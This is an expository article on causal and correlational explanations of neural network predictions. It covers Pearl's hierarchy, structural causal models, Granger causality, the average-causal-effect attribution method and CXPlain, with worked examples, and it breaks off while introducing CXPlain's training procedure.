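# Causal and correlational explanations of neural network predictions

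## What it means to explain a prediction causally

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match known examples. The trained network then turns each new input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. Explaining a prediction means saying why this input led to this output. A correlational explanation describes which features go along with the output across many cases. A causal explanation describes how the output would change if someone changed a feature. The two often coincide, so people can easily mistake one for the other, and in medicine or lending that mistake can hurt people.

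### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project spanning several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived; guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They were wary of the neural networks because another method, which learned readable if-then rules, had produced a rule predicting a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients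 with a history of asthma than for pneumonia patients in general.

The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below the average. Without hospital care, asthmatics run a much higher risk. A model meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home might therefore have included some of those who most needed hospital care.

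Anyone could find the asthma rule in the list of rules and delete it. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, and anyone could fix it there by changing one weight. The networks had no single rule or weight that anyone could edit. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the pattern too, though they inferred this from the rule-based system and did not measure it. They name ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma field. The deciding concern was that the networks might have learned other patterns nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also get prompt treatment, which could lead the model to rate them as low-risk. This concern had some basis. When the researchers later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets, it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease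 or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns too.

Whether asthma lowers the risk depends on which of two causal systems the question is about. One is the network, or whatever model is used in its place, which turns the fields of a record into a number. If the asthma field in a record is switched from "no" to "yes" and the model is run again, the predicted risk goes down. Asthma therefore lowers the *predicted* risk, and an explanation to that effect is correct. The other system is the world of patients, illnesses and doctors that produced the records. There, intensive care kept patients with asthma alive, not the disease itself.

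The effect of asthma on pneumonia deaths depends on the care hospitals give. Under their current practice, a history of asthma leads to faster care and therefore to fewer deaths. If asthmatics got the same care as everyone else, asthma would make death more likely. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accordingly rates the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under existing care, whereas a hospital that acts on the model changes that care and so changes the mechanism that made the forecast right.

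### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions of this kind into three levels. The lowest is association, a statistical dependence between two quantities in data observed without deliberately changing anything. This level includes P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x holds. The second level is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that whatever normally determines it no longer does. Pearl writes this as do(x = a), so P(y | do(x = a)) is the probability of y after somebody has set x to a. The third level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different and all unaffected background conditions had stayed the same.

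*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug trial in which the three levels of the hierarchy give very different impressions. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. Ninety-five per cent of these people also have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors cannot see the resistance, so they give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of those without it. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Among the untreated, 70 per cent of the resistant and 30 per cent of the rest survive.

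In the records of this population, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not, so the association favours the drug by about 0.42. If we intervened and gave the drug to everybody, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40 per cent would survive if we withheld it from everybody. The effect of the drug on survival is therefore 0.25 - 0.40 = -0.15. The association has the wrong sign because resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It leads, through blood pressure, to a prescription, and it also keeps people alive.

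The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived had they taken it. Only the resistant patients would have, and they make up about 2 per cent of that group. No experiment could measure this number directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug, so we calculate it from the equations of the model.

Evidence from one level does not in general settle questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, and give a small example. Three variables, X, Z and Y, each take the value 0 or 1. In one model, X is a coin toss, Z copies X except for a chance *a* of flipping the value, and Y copies Z except for a chance *b* of flipping it. In the other, the chain is reversed, so Y is the coin toss, Z copies Y with error *b*, and X copies Z with error *a*. The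 two models generate exactly the same data. Yet if both error rates are 0.1, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 82 per cent of cases under the first model and in 50 per cent under the second. More observations of X, Z and Y cannot show which model is right, so a researcher needs other information to determine the direction of causation.

### Three ways to write causes down

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and an unmodelled background term:

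vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of vᵢ (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background term. A probability distribution over the background terms completes the model. The drug example is an SCM with one equation each for blood pressure, the prescription and survival. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the others unchanged.

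A counterfactual takes one more step. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) illustrates this with Pearl's example of a slippery floor. The season affects how likely rain is, the neighbours run their sprinkler only outside the rainy season, rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. On a summer day without rain, the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery. The counterfactual question is whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. To answer it, one first infers the background terms from the day's events, including whatever kept the rain away. One then replaces the sprinkler's equation with "off" and recomputes everything downstream. With neither rain nor sprinkler, the floor would have been dry and therefore not slippery.

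Researchers can use an SCM to answer questions at all three levels, but they must know or assume every equation and the distribution of the background terms.

A causal Bayesian network asks for less. It consists of a directed acyclic graph, meaning a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they started, and a probability table or function for each variable given its parents. The arrows stand for causation. The probability of any full set of values is the product of the separate factors:

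P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

For the slippery floor this gives P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). An intervention that sets the variables X to the values x deletes the factors for X and puts x into the ones that remain. The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all variables Vᵢ outside X, with X = x

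If somebody turns the sprinkler off, the factor P(sprinkler | season) is removed and the chance of rain stays the same. Noticing that the sprinkler is off, however, makes it more likely that it is the rainy season, and therefore that it will rain.

With enough observed data, a researcher can estimate every factor in the product without knowing any equation. But the graph must be right, and the simple formula holds only if no two variables in the graph share a cause outside it. In the drug example, resistance is such a hidden cause. Knowing the graph still helps there. A researcher who knows that prescriptions depend on resistance only through blood pressure can compare treated with untreated patients within each blood-pressure group, then average the two differences, weighting each group by its size. This recovers the true effect of -0.15 from the same records that suggested 0.42. A causal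 Bayesian network cannot in general supply a counterfactual about a single case, because the graph and the probabilities do not determine the equations.

Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in the 1960s, does without a graph altogether. A quantity x Granger-causes y if y is predicted better with x than with all the other available information alone. The original setting is time series. There, as MathWorld's *Granger Causality* defines it, X does *not* Granger-cause Y if

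P(Yₜ ≤ y | past of X, Y and Z) = P(Yₜ ≤ y | past of Y and Z)

for every value y, where Z is whatever other information the researcher has decided to include. The usual test fits a linear regression on the last p values of each series,

Yₜ = c + Σⱼ αⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼXₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

and asks whether all the β coefficients are zero. Suppose yesterday's barometer reading improves a forecast of today's rain that otherwise uses only past rainfall. Then the barometer Granger-causes rain, relative to the rainfall record. Include a perfect measurement of air pressure in the other information, and the barometer has nothing left to add.

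The user must therefore specify in advance the other information to include and a prediction model that suits the data. A poor choice of either can make the test misleading. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns that if a third process drives both series, the test can come out positive even though manipulating one series would leave the other unchanged, just as forcing a barometer's needle down does not bring rain. Despite its name, Granger causality measures association, and it can be used to infer the effect of an intervention only if the other information covers the common causes.

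### One network and two inputs

A very small network is enough to show how these ideas differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a function of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Their inputs always agree. In the version used here, the inputs agree 90 per cent of the time, and each equals 1 in half of all cases. Both inputs are then 1 in 45 per cent of cases, both are 0 in another 45 per cent, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5 per cent. The question is how much x₂ matters to the output.

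| What someone asks about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| How strongly does it go along with the output? | 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 |
| What does changing the input x₂ alone do to the output? | 0 |
| What does changing x₂ in the world do, if x₂ causes x₁? | 0.8 |
| What does changing x₂ in the world do, if x₁ causes x₂ or both have a common cause? | 0 |

The first row compares cases. The output is 1 in nine out of ten cases where x₂ is 1, and in one out of ten where x₂ is 0. The second row describes an experiment on the network that overwrites x₂ and leaves x₁ as it was. The output does not change, because the function never uses x₂.

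The last two rows describe experiments on the world, after which the network receives the resulting inputs. Say the network approves loans, x₁ records whether an applicant earns above some threshold, and x₂ records whether the applicant has a diploma. If having a diploma causes the higher earnings, and nothing else links the two, then getting a diploma raises the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the network doesn't use x₂. If family background accounts for both the diploma and the earnings, getting a diploma doesn't change the chance of approval.

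The result of applying Granger's criterion here depends on what other information the predictor has. Knowing x₂ alone raises the accuracy of a guess about the output from 50 to 90 per cent, but x₂ adds nothing if the predictor already has x₁, which makes the guess perfect.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the two systems by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the object and one for the value that enters the algorithm. Normally the second equals the first. An experiment on the network cuts that link, so the only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output, which nobody disputes. It doesn't matter whether diplomas raise earnings. An experiment on the world leaves the link in place, so its result depends on the relation between diplomas and earnings. Much of the argument over Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for an output among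 the inputs, is about whether a feature like x₂ should get any credit.

### Reasons to ask for causes, and an objection

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the best-known philosophical defence of explanations in terms of change. On his account, explaining an outcome means showing how it depends on other factors, so that one can answer "what if things had been different?" by describing what would happen under an intervention. A barometer reading helps to predict a storm but does not explain it, because moving the needle does not affect the weather. By the same standard, x₂ does not explain the output of the two-input network, however well it predicts it. Most people who want a prediction explained want to know what would change it, though a pattern may be enough for an insurer who will never intervene in anybody's care.

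Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, start from what the recipient will do with the explanation. They distinguish explanations of what led to an outcome, of why a different outcome did not occur (or what would have happened given other information), and of how to get a better outcome. The last two kinds are plainly about changes.

An engineer debugging the pneumonia model wants to know which fields raise or lower the predicted risk when their values change, and an experiment on the network is the right way to find out. An auditor's job is harder, as in Parafita and Vitrià's example of race in predictions of reoffending. The auditor can start by changing a race field and watching the output, but a network without that field can still respond to where a person lives, which race may have influenced. Only a causal account of the world connects race to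 where the person lives. Someone turned down for a loan also needs such an account, because they cannot edit a field in a record. They can get a diploma, and whether that is good advice depends on the last two rows of the table.

Parafita and Vitrià also object to a popular kind of explanation that is called "counterfactual" but doesn't rely on an intervention. This method searches for an input that resembles the original but gets a different output, then presents the differences between the two inputs as the reasons for the decision. They point out that some of those differences may be present only because they usually accompany the feature that changed the output. In Pearl's kind of counterfactual, someone first chooses a change and then observes its effect on the output.

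One serious objection is that explaining a network's predictions doesn't require causal theory. Economists and epidemiologists need the theory because they don't know the equations of an economy or a disease and often can't experiment. A trained network's equations are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can run the network as often as they like. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that every causal quantity can be computed directly from a fully specified SCM. If this objection is right, it is enough to change the input, run the network again and record the difference.

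This is correct for the network itself, and it removes the main difficulty of causal inference, which is that the mechanism is hidden. But someone still has to choose which differences to report. The pneumonia records had 46 fields. Even if each held only a yes or a no, there would be about 70 trillion possible records, and a complete list of the outputs would explain nothing to anybody. Someone has to choose which variables to change and what new values to give them. Janzing and colleagues note that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense until one has said what the input should have been instead. Someone also has to decide whether the other variables stay as they were in the case at hand, take typical values from the population, or shift as they would in the world. For the two-input network, leaving x₁ alone gives x₂ an effect of 0, while letting x₁ shift can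 give it an effect of 0.8, and the file contains no equations for how x₁ would shift. If Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are right in *Position* that claims about the insides of language models often go beyond the level of evidence behind them, then having all the weights does not make people careful about these choices either.

A number can also be easy to compute and mean very little. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which stood for "normal" or "not measured", and no record contained a rate between 40 and 120. If a researcher enters 80, an ordinary heart rate, the model will still return a risk. But 80 is an off-distribution input, a value or combination of values that the training data never or hardly ever contains. The risk therefore depends on how the training procedure happened to set the model's output for a range with no patients.

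## Treating the network itself as a structural causal model

Anyone who changes one input to a network and runs it again must also decide how to set the other inputs. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, let the other inputs vary as they do in the training data and average the outputs. As far as they knew, theirs was the first attribution method (a way of scoring how much each feature contributed to an output) derived from causal theory.

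### From layers to equations

In a feedforward network, each neuron computes its value from the values in the layer before, and nothing loops back. The network is already a set of equations like those of an SCM, and its graph has an arrow from each neuron to the neurons it feeds. These equations need no background terms, because the same inputs always give the same output. Only the input neurons have no equations, since their values come from outside the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give these neurons background terms that stand for whatever produced the record or photograph.

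An explanation in terms of inputs and outputs can do without the hidden neurons. Suppose a network has two of them, h₁ = g(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = g(x₁ - x₂), and the output is y = 2h₁ + h₂. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

y = 2g(x₁ + x₂) + g(x₁ - x₂)

Repeating the substitution layer by layer reduces a deeper network to a smaller SCM with arrows directly from the inputs to the output. This SCM produces exactly the same outputs as the full network.

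### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting input xᵢ to a as

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] - baseline

The first term is the interventional expectation, the average output when someone sets xᵢ to a and the other inputs vary as usual. The baseline is the average of this expectation over all possible values of xᵢ. Without better information, the method treats every value between the feature's minimum and maximum as equally likely. A positive ACE therefore means that setting xᵢ to a gives a higher output, on average, than setting it to an arbitrary value.

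The two-input network from the previous section outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Setting x₁ to 1 gives an output of 1, and the baseline is 0.5, so the ACE is 0.5. Setting x₁ to 0 gives an ACE of -0.5. The average output is 0.5 whatever value x₂ is set to, so the ACE of x₂ is 0, as it should be when intervening on a network that ignores x₂.

The uniform baseline can be a problem when the data has gaps. In the pneumonia records, no patient had a heart rate between 40 and 120, yet the baseline would include the model's outputs for that whole range. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do let users substitute a more realistic distribution of interventions or a single reference value.

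### What the inputs may not do to one another

Using the training data for the other inputs is correct only if setting xᵢ does not affect them. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, after an intervention "the intervened input neuron is d-separated from all other input neurons". Two variables are d-separated when every path of arrows between them is blocked, so that neither carries information about the other. The intervention removes the arrows into xᵢ, which cuts any path through a cause that xᵢ shares with another input. A path through the output is already blocked, because two causes of the same effect do not become associated unless someone selects cases by that effect. An arrow from one input to another could also connect them, but the proposition assumes that there are no such arrows.

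Under that assumption,

P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ = a)) = P(xⱼ), for every other input xⱼ

and the same holds for the other inputs taken together. Their observed means and covariances (measures of how two quantities vary together) can therefore stand in for the interventional ones. The intervened input itself now has mean a and no longer varies with anything.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues think the assumption that inputs don't cause one another suits images. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other because the same object produced them both, but changing one pixel doesn't alter the next. The assumption is a poor fit for many tabular datasets, since age affects blood pressure and education affects income. *Causal Dependence Plots* gives an example with parental income, school funding and graduates' starting salaries. The curve for parental income can have a different shape when funding is held at its observed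 values than when funding responds to income.

Janzing and colleagues' distinction implies that the assumption holds automatically when the ACE describes an experiment on the network. It becomes a substantial claim only when someone interprets the ACE as the effect of changing something about a patient or an applicant.

Even when the causal model is the network itself, the averaging can produce unusual inputs. In the two-input example, half the cases averaged for x₁ = 1 have x₂ = 0, compared with only a tenth of the cases with x₁ = 1 in the data.

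Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, can violate the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. If every input comes from outside the network, one can unroll the network over time and treat it as a feedforward network. But some recurrent networks use their prediction for one step as the input for the next, so earlier inputs cause later ones. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the chosen input to a value a in every training sequence, let the network run, and compute means and covariances from the resulting sequences. This takes a separate pass through the training data for each value of a, whereas for a feedforward network they compute these statistics once. To reduce the computation, they go back only as far as the steps on which the output strongly depends, judging this from the output's derivatives.

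### Estimating the average

The obvious way to estimate E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] is to set xᵢ to a in every training record, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this takes too long and that the estimate would vary too much when there are many inputs. The first objection is reasonable, but the second is weaker because the average's error depends on how much the output varies and how many records there are, not directly on the number of inputs. For an output between 0 and 1, a random sample of 10,000 records gives a standard error of at most 0.005.

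Their alternative is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. Let μ be the vector of means after the intervention, with a in position i and the ordinary averages elsewhere. Then

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x - μ) + ½(x - μ)ᵀH(x - μ)

where ∇f(μ) is the list of slopes at μ and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. Now take the average over the inputs. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so the slope term disappears. The products of deviations average to covariances, which leaves

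E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

with every covariance that involves xᵢ set to zero. Computing the whole Hessian is slow for large inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate the sum by running the network at μ and at points very slightly to either side of it, along the directions in which the data vary. On a network for handwritten digits, this cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

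The derivation assumes smooth activation functions. Many networks, including one of the paper's own test networks, instead use ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) and so has two straight pieces. A network built from straight pieces has second derivatives of zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. The second-order term therefore vanishes, and the estimate reduces to f(μ), the network's output for the average input. Consider f = max(0, x₁ + x₂), where x₂ is 1 or -1 with equal probability. Setting x₁ to -0.5 gives an output of 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.25, but the estimate is f(-0.5, 0) = 0. A curved final step, such as one that converts scores to probabilities, restores some of the second-order term, but the kinks in the hidden layers still contribute nothing.

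After computing the interventional expectation at evenly spaced values of a, Chattopadhyay and colleagues fit a polynomial to the results, which they call a causal regressor. A Bayesian procedure chooses the polynomial's degree and limits overfitting, and integrating the curve gives the baseline. The fit also provides an uncertainty estimate, which users can use to decide where to compute more points. The regression is ordinary curve-fitting, but the result is causal because the points it is fitted to come from interventions on the network.

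Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that no existing attribution method could offer such a global view of a feature. But if the inputs don't cause one another, the exact version of this curve is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that Friedman's plot has the same formula as Pearl's "back-door adjustment" for confounders. The drug trial's comparison within blood-pressure groups was an adjustment of this kind.

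### A product of two inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate the averaging by applying a rival method, Integrated Gradients, to the function f(a, b) = ab. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. It scores each feature by multiplying the feature's change by the average slope of the output in that feature along the line. From a baseline of [2, 2] to the input [3, 5], a changes by 1 and the slope in a, which equals b, averages 3.5, so the score for a is 3.5. The score for b is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. For the input [3, 100], from the same baseline, the scores are 51 and 245.

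Chattopadhyay and colleagues find this misleading because the score for a rises from about 3.5 to about 51, although a is 3 both times and the baseline is the same. They argue that b alone accounts for the change in output from 15 to 300. That is true, but Integrated Gradients compares each input with the baseline [2, 2], not with the other input. The score for a rises because the effect of a on the output depends on b. Moving a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100.

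To compute the ACE, suppose a and b are independent and uniform on 0 to 10. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 5 = 15. The baseline is 5 × 5 = 25, so the ACE is 15 - 25 = -10, whatever b is. The Taylor estimate happens to be exact here.

This gives one stable statement about a = 3 that holds for the whole population. It also avoids a familiar weakness of slopes, which can be zero where the function is flat even if a larger change would greatly affect the output. But it may do little to explain a particular prediction. Raising a by 1 adds nothing to the output when b is 0 and adds 10 when b is 10, yet the ACE rises by 5 in both cases. For the input [3, 10], the two scores are -10 and 25, which add up to 15, while the output of 30 is only 5 above average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that their scores need not add up to this difference, since they measure each feature's causal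 strength separately.

Averaging can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. If b is uniform on -5 to 5, the average output is 0 for every value of a, so the ACE is also 0, even though changing a changes the output in almost every individual case. This counts against the claim that the ACE satisfies "sensitivity", the requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if changing it changes the output.

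### Are gradients and LIME correlational?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce the ACE as a causal replacement for two families of methods that they say fall short of causation. One family relies on gradients, the slopes of the output in each input, but the paper's own definition of an individual causal effect shows how to read a gradient causally. It defines the effect of setting xᵢ to a as the output for one particular input with xᵢ changed to a, minus the output for that input unchanged. A gradient is this effect per unit of change when the change is very small, so it measures the effect of an intervention on the network. Integrated Gradients averages many such effects along a line.

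In an appendix, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that gradients can still rank features wrongly. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1000, the product x₁x₂ has a slope of 1000 with respect to x₁ and 5 with respect to x₂, although they think x₂ contributes more to the output of 5000. Whether it does depends on the values the inputs are compared with. Setting either input to 0 removes the whole 5000, and setting either to 1 removes similar amounts (4000 for x₁, 4995 for x₂).

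The other family includes LIME, which explains one prediction by creating many altered copies of the input, running the network on each, and fitting a linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that regression finds correlations. This is often true of observational data, where features vary together for reasons the regression doesn't account for. LIME, however, alters the features itself. When it alters them independently at random, the data resemble those of a randomised trial, and the coefficients estimate the effects of interventions on the network. These estimates can still be poor if the network is far from linear near the original input, or if the altered copies are unlike the data the network was trained on.

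For f(a, b) = ab, the methods give these scores for a:

| Method | Input [3, 5] | Input [3, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 10 |
| LIME, with small, independent, symmetric changes | 5 | 10 |
| Individual causal effect of setting a to 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients from [2, 2] | 3.5 | 6 |
| ACE, with both inputs uniform on 0 to 10 | -10 | -10 |

Every row describes interventions on the same function. The numbers differ because the interventions have different sizes and starting points, and because only the ACE averages over b.

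### The four experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on the Iris dataset to classify flowers into three species from petal and sepal measurements, then plotted a causal regressor for each feature. Small petals raised the network's score for setosa, medium petals for versicolor, and large petals for virginica. A decision tree trained on the same data had matching thresholds, and plots of the raw data showed the same order. However, there was no known correct explanation of the network to compare against, and a purely correlational explanation would also have matched the tree and the plots.

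The second experiment used artificial sequences of numbers. In each, the first three values clustered around 1 for one class and around -1 for the other, and the rest were noise. A very small recurrent network reached 98.94 per cent accuracy. The ACE scores for the first three inputs were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, compared with 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2 for Integrated Gradients. The researchers then replaced one input at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9 and the third none. The network had evidently learned to decide without the third input, as the ACE score of 0 suggested, even though that input carries information about the class.

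This is the paper's best evidence, because it checks the scores against an independent experiment on the same network. The result is less one-sided than Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest. The ACE was right about the third input, but it scored the second above the first, and the replacements strongly support the opposite order. Integrated Gradients put the first two in the right order. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute its score for the third to correlations between the inputs. Those correlations could have affected the score only through the trained weights, since the method doesn't use the data. Alternatively, the third input may affect the output when the first two are uninformative, as they may be along the path from the baseline.

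The third network learned to predict the course of aircraft from NASA flight recordings, with its outputs fed back as inputs. On one flight the runway was slippery, the pilot could not brake in time, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. The ACE showed strong effects of sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll on the predicted sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, from inputs up to 7 seconds earlier. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and the Integrated Gradients maps for the two flights did not differ as clearly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the ACE agrees with the flight data recorder's report, but the report describes what happened to the aircraft, so this agreement cannot establish which inputs the network used.

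For the last experiment, the researchers trained a generator that turns 20 numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. Ten of the numbers select the digit, and the other ten can capture variations in style. Part of the answer was known in advance, because each selector causes its digit's image by design. The ACE was indeed positive for the pixels where the digit appears. One style number affected rotation, another affected scale, and the rest had no visible effect. The researchers confirmed this by changing each number and looking at the images. The style numbers are independent by construction, so the assumption about inputs holds. The researchers could sample from the generator directly, so they didn't use the Taylor estimate, and the experiment doesn't test it.

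### Later versions

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) uses causal effects during training. An expert specifies the expected shape of a feature's effect, such as rising, U-shaped or zero, and training penalises the network when the gradient of its learned effect departs from that shape. For instance, in data on very active people, a high calorie intake may correlate with a low body mass index. An expert who knows that eating more raises the index can stop the network from learning the opposite. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) uses the average causal effect to help networks generalise to data from new sources.

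Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add connections between inputs that cause one another and reuse the Taylor estimate. They also compare several methods with reference values for the total effects in the world. The original ACE had a lower average error than Integrated Gradients on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the lung cancer data, its error was 0.78, against 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. On their artificial data, the extra connections reduced the error from 0.08 to 0.04 for a feature that acts only through other features. Some of the original ACE's error is expected because it measures effects on the network without disturbing the other inputs.

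*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises causal methods for using inputs as small as single pixels, because a person learns little from such inputs about how to change the algorithm's behaviour.

Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the variation in a network's output originates with each feature. They illustrate this with a relay race in which runner A hands over the baton late, B falls further behind, and C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay B added to A's. The measure comes from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), and Saha and colleagues adapt it to neural networks.

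They first write each input as a function of the background terms U in an SCM of the inputs. The intrinsic causal contribution of feature j, given that the terms in a set I are already known, is

φ(U_I, Uⱼ) - φ(U_I), where φ(U_I) = Var(E[y | U_I]) / Var(y)

This is the extra share of the output's variance that Uⱼ explains. The share depends on which terms are already known, so Saha and colleagues average it, either over all orders in which one could learn the terms or only over orders that put causes before effects.

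Suppose diplomas cause earnings in the earlier example, where the loan network uses earnings and ignores diplomas. Knowing whether someone has a diploma moves the expected output to 0.9 or 0.1, which accounts for 64 per cent of the output's variance. Placing causes before effects therefore gives diplomas 0.64 and earnings 0.36. If earnings cause diplomas instead, earnings get 1 and diplomas get 0. The ACE of diplomas is 0 in both cases. Saha and colleagues therefore need to know the causal graph of the inputs, and they assume that no two inputs share a hidden common cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumptions, allowing hidden common causes but ruling out effects between inputs.

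If the inputs are independent, the intrinsic contributions reduce to the older Sobol' indices, which divide an output's variance among single features and combinations of features. For the output ab, with both inputs uniform on 0 to 10, each input alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance and their interaction for the remaining 1/7, which the method splits equally between them. The separate ACE curves for a and b cannot represent this interaction.

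Saha and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data, on car fuel consumption and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States. They had no known correct scores to compare against, so they set the features each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the output changed. Lower values are better. On the artificial data, nearly all the methods tied. On the car data, the two versions of the new measure scored 2.52, against 2.72 for the best competing method, and on COMPAS they scored 5.17 and 5.18, against 5.48. These margins are small, and setting inputs to zero doesn't test whether a feature's influence is its own or inherited.

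In the artificial data, the feature W affects the outcome only through two other features, and Saha and colleagues think its negligible score is to be expected. Their definition doesn't support that reasoning, because diplomas in the loan example also act only through earnings and still receive 64 per cent of the credit.

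## Granger causality as a measure of feature importance: CXPlain

The average causal effect measures how a network's output changes when someone sets an input. A user may instead want to know which inputs helped the network get the answer right. For this, Granger's criterion suggests leaving out one input and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, used this idea to train a network that scores its own inputs. Schwab and Karlen then developed CXPlain, which applies it to models that have already been trained.

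### Attention weights that match importance

An attentive mixture of experts gives each feature, or group of features, its own small network, called an expert. Expert i receives only xᵢ and computes a contribution Eᵢ(xᵢ). Further small networks, called gates, take the internal states of all the experts as input and give each expert a weight aᵢ. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum

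y = Σᵢ aᵢEᵢ(xᵢ)

It is tempting to read aᵢ as the importance of feature i. But ordinary training rewards only accurate outputs, so the weights need not track importance, and they can collapse onto a single expert. Schwab and colleagues therefore trained a set of auxiliary predictors alongside the main network. One of these receives the internal states of all the experts, and each of the others receives all but one. If leaving out expert i raises the error, its feature carries information that the other features lack. The training objective combines two penalties:

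total loss = (1 - α) × prediction loss + α × Granger-causal loss

The second penalty grows as the weights depart from the measured rises in error, and α sets how much it counts.

Schwab and colleagues tested this on demand for prescription medicines in England, with six groups of features. The squared correlation between the weights and the rises in error was 0.84 with the extra penalty and 0.19 without it. The penalty made the forecasts slightly less accurate, raising their percentage error from 33.08 to 33.85, compared with 32.79 for an ordinary recurrent network. In a second test, the network learned to distinguish five cancers using the activity of 100 genes in 801 people. They found support in the medical literature for all ten of its top links between genes and cancers, but for only two when they trained it without the penalty. This is limited evidence that the weights explain the network's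 predictions, because the literature describes how genes relate to cancer in the world, and a network can classify tumours well by using other genes.

The weights can also miss part of a feature's effect because every gate receives the states of all the experts. Information can therefore leak between features, although Schwab and colleagues argue that giving each feature its own expert prevents this. Suppose expert 1 always contributes 1, expert 2 always contributes -1, and feature 3 determines which of the two gets nearly all the weight. Feature 3 then decides the output, although its own weight is close to zero. The extra penalty discourages such a solution but does not rule it out.

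### How CXPlain works

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, removed the need for a special architecture. They leave the original model f as it is and train a second network, the explanation model, to predict which features matter to f. Its training targets come from the following steps, which they carry out for every training example x with correct answer y:

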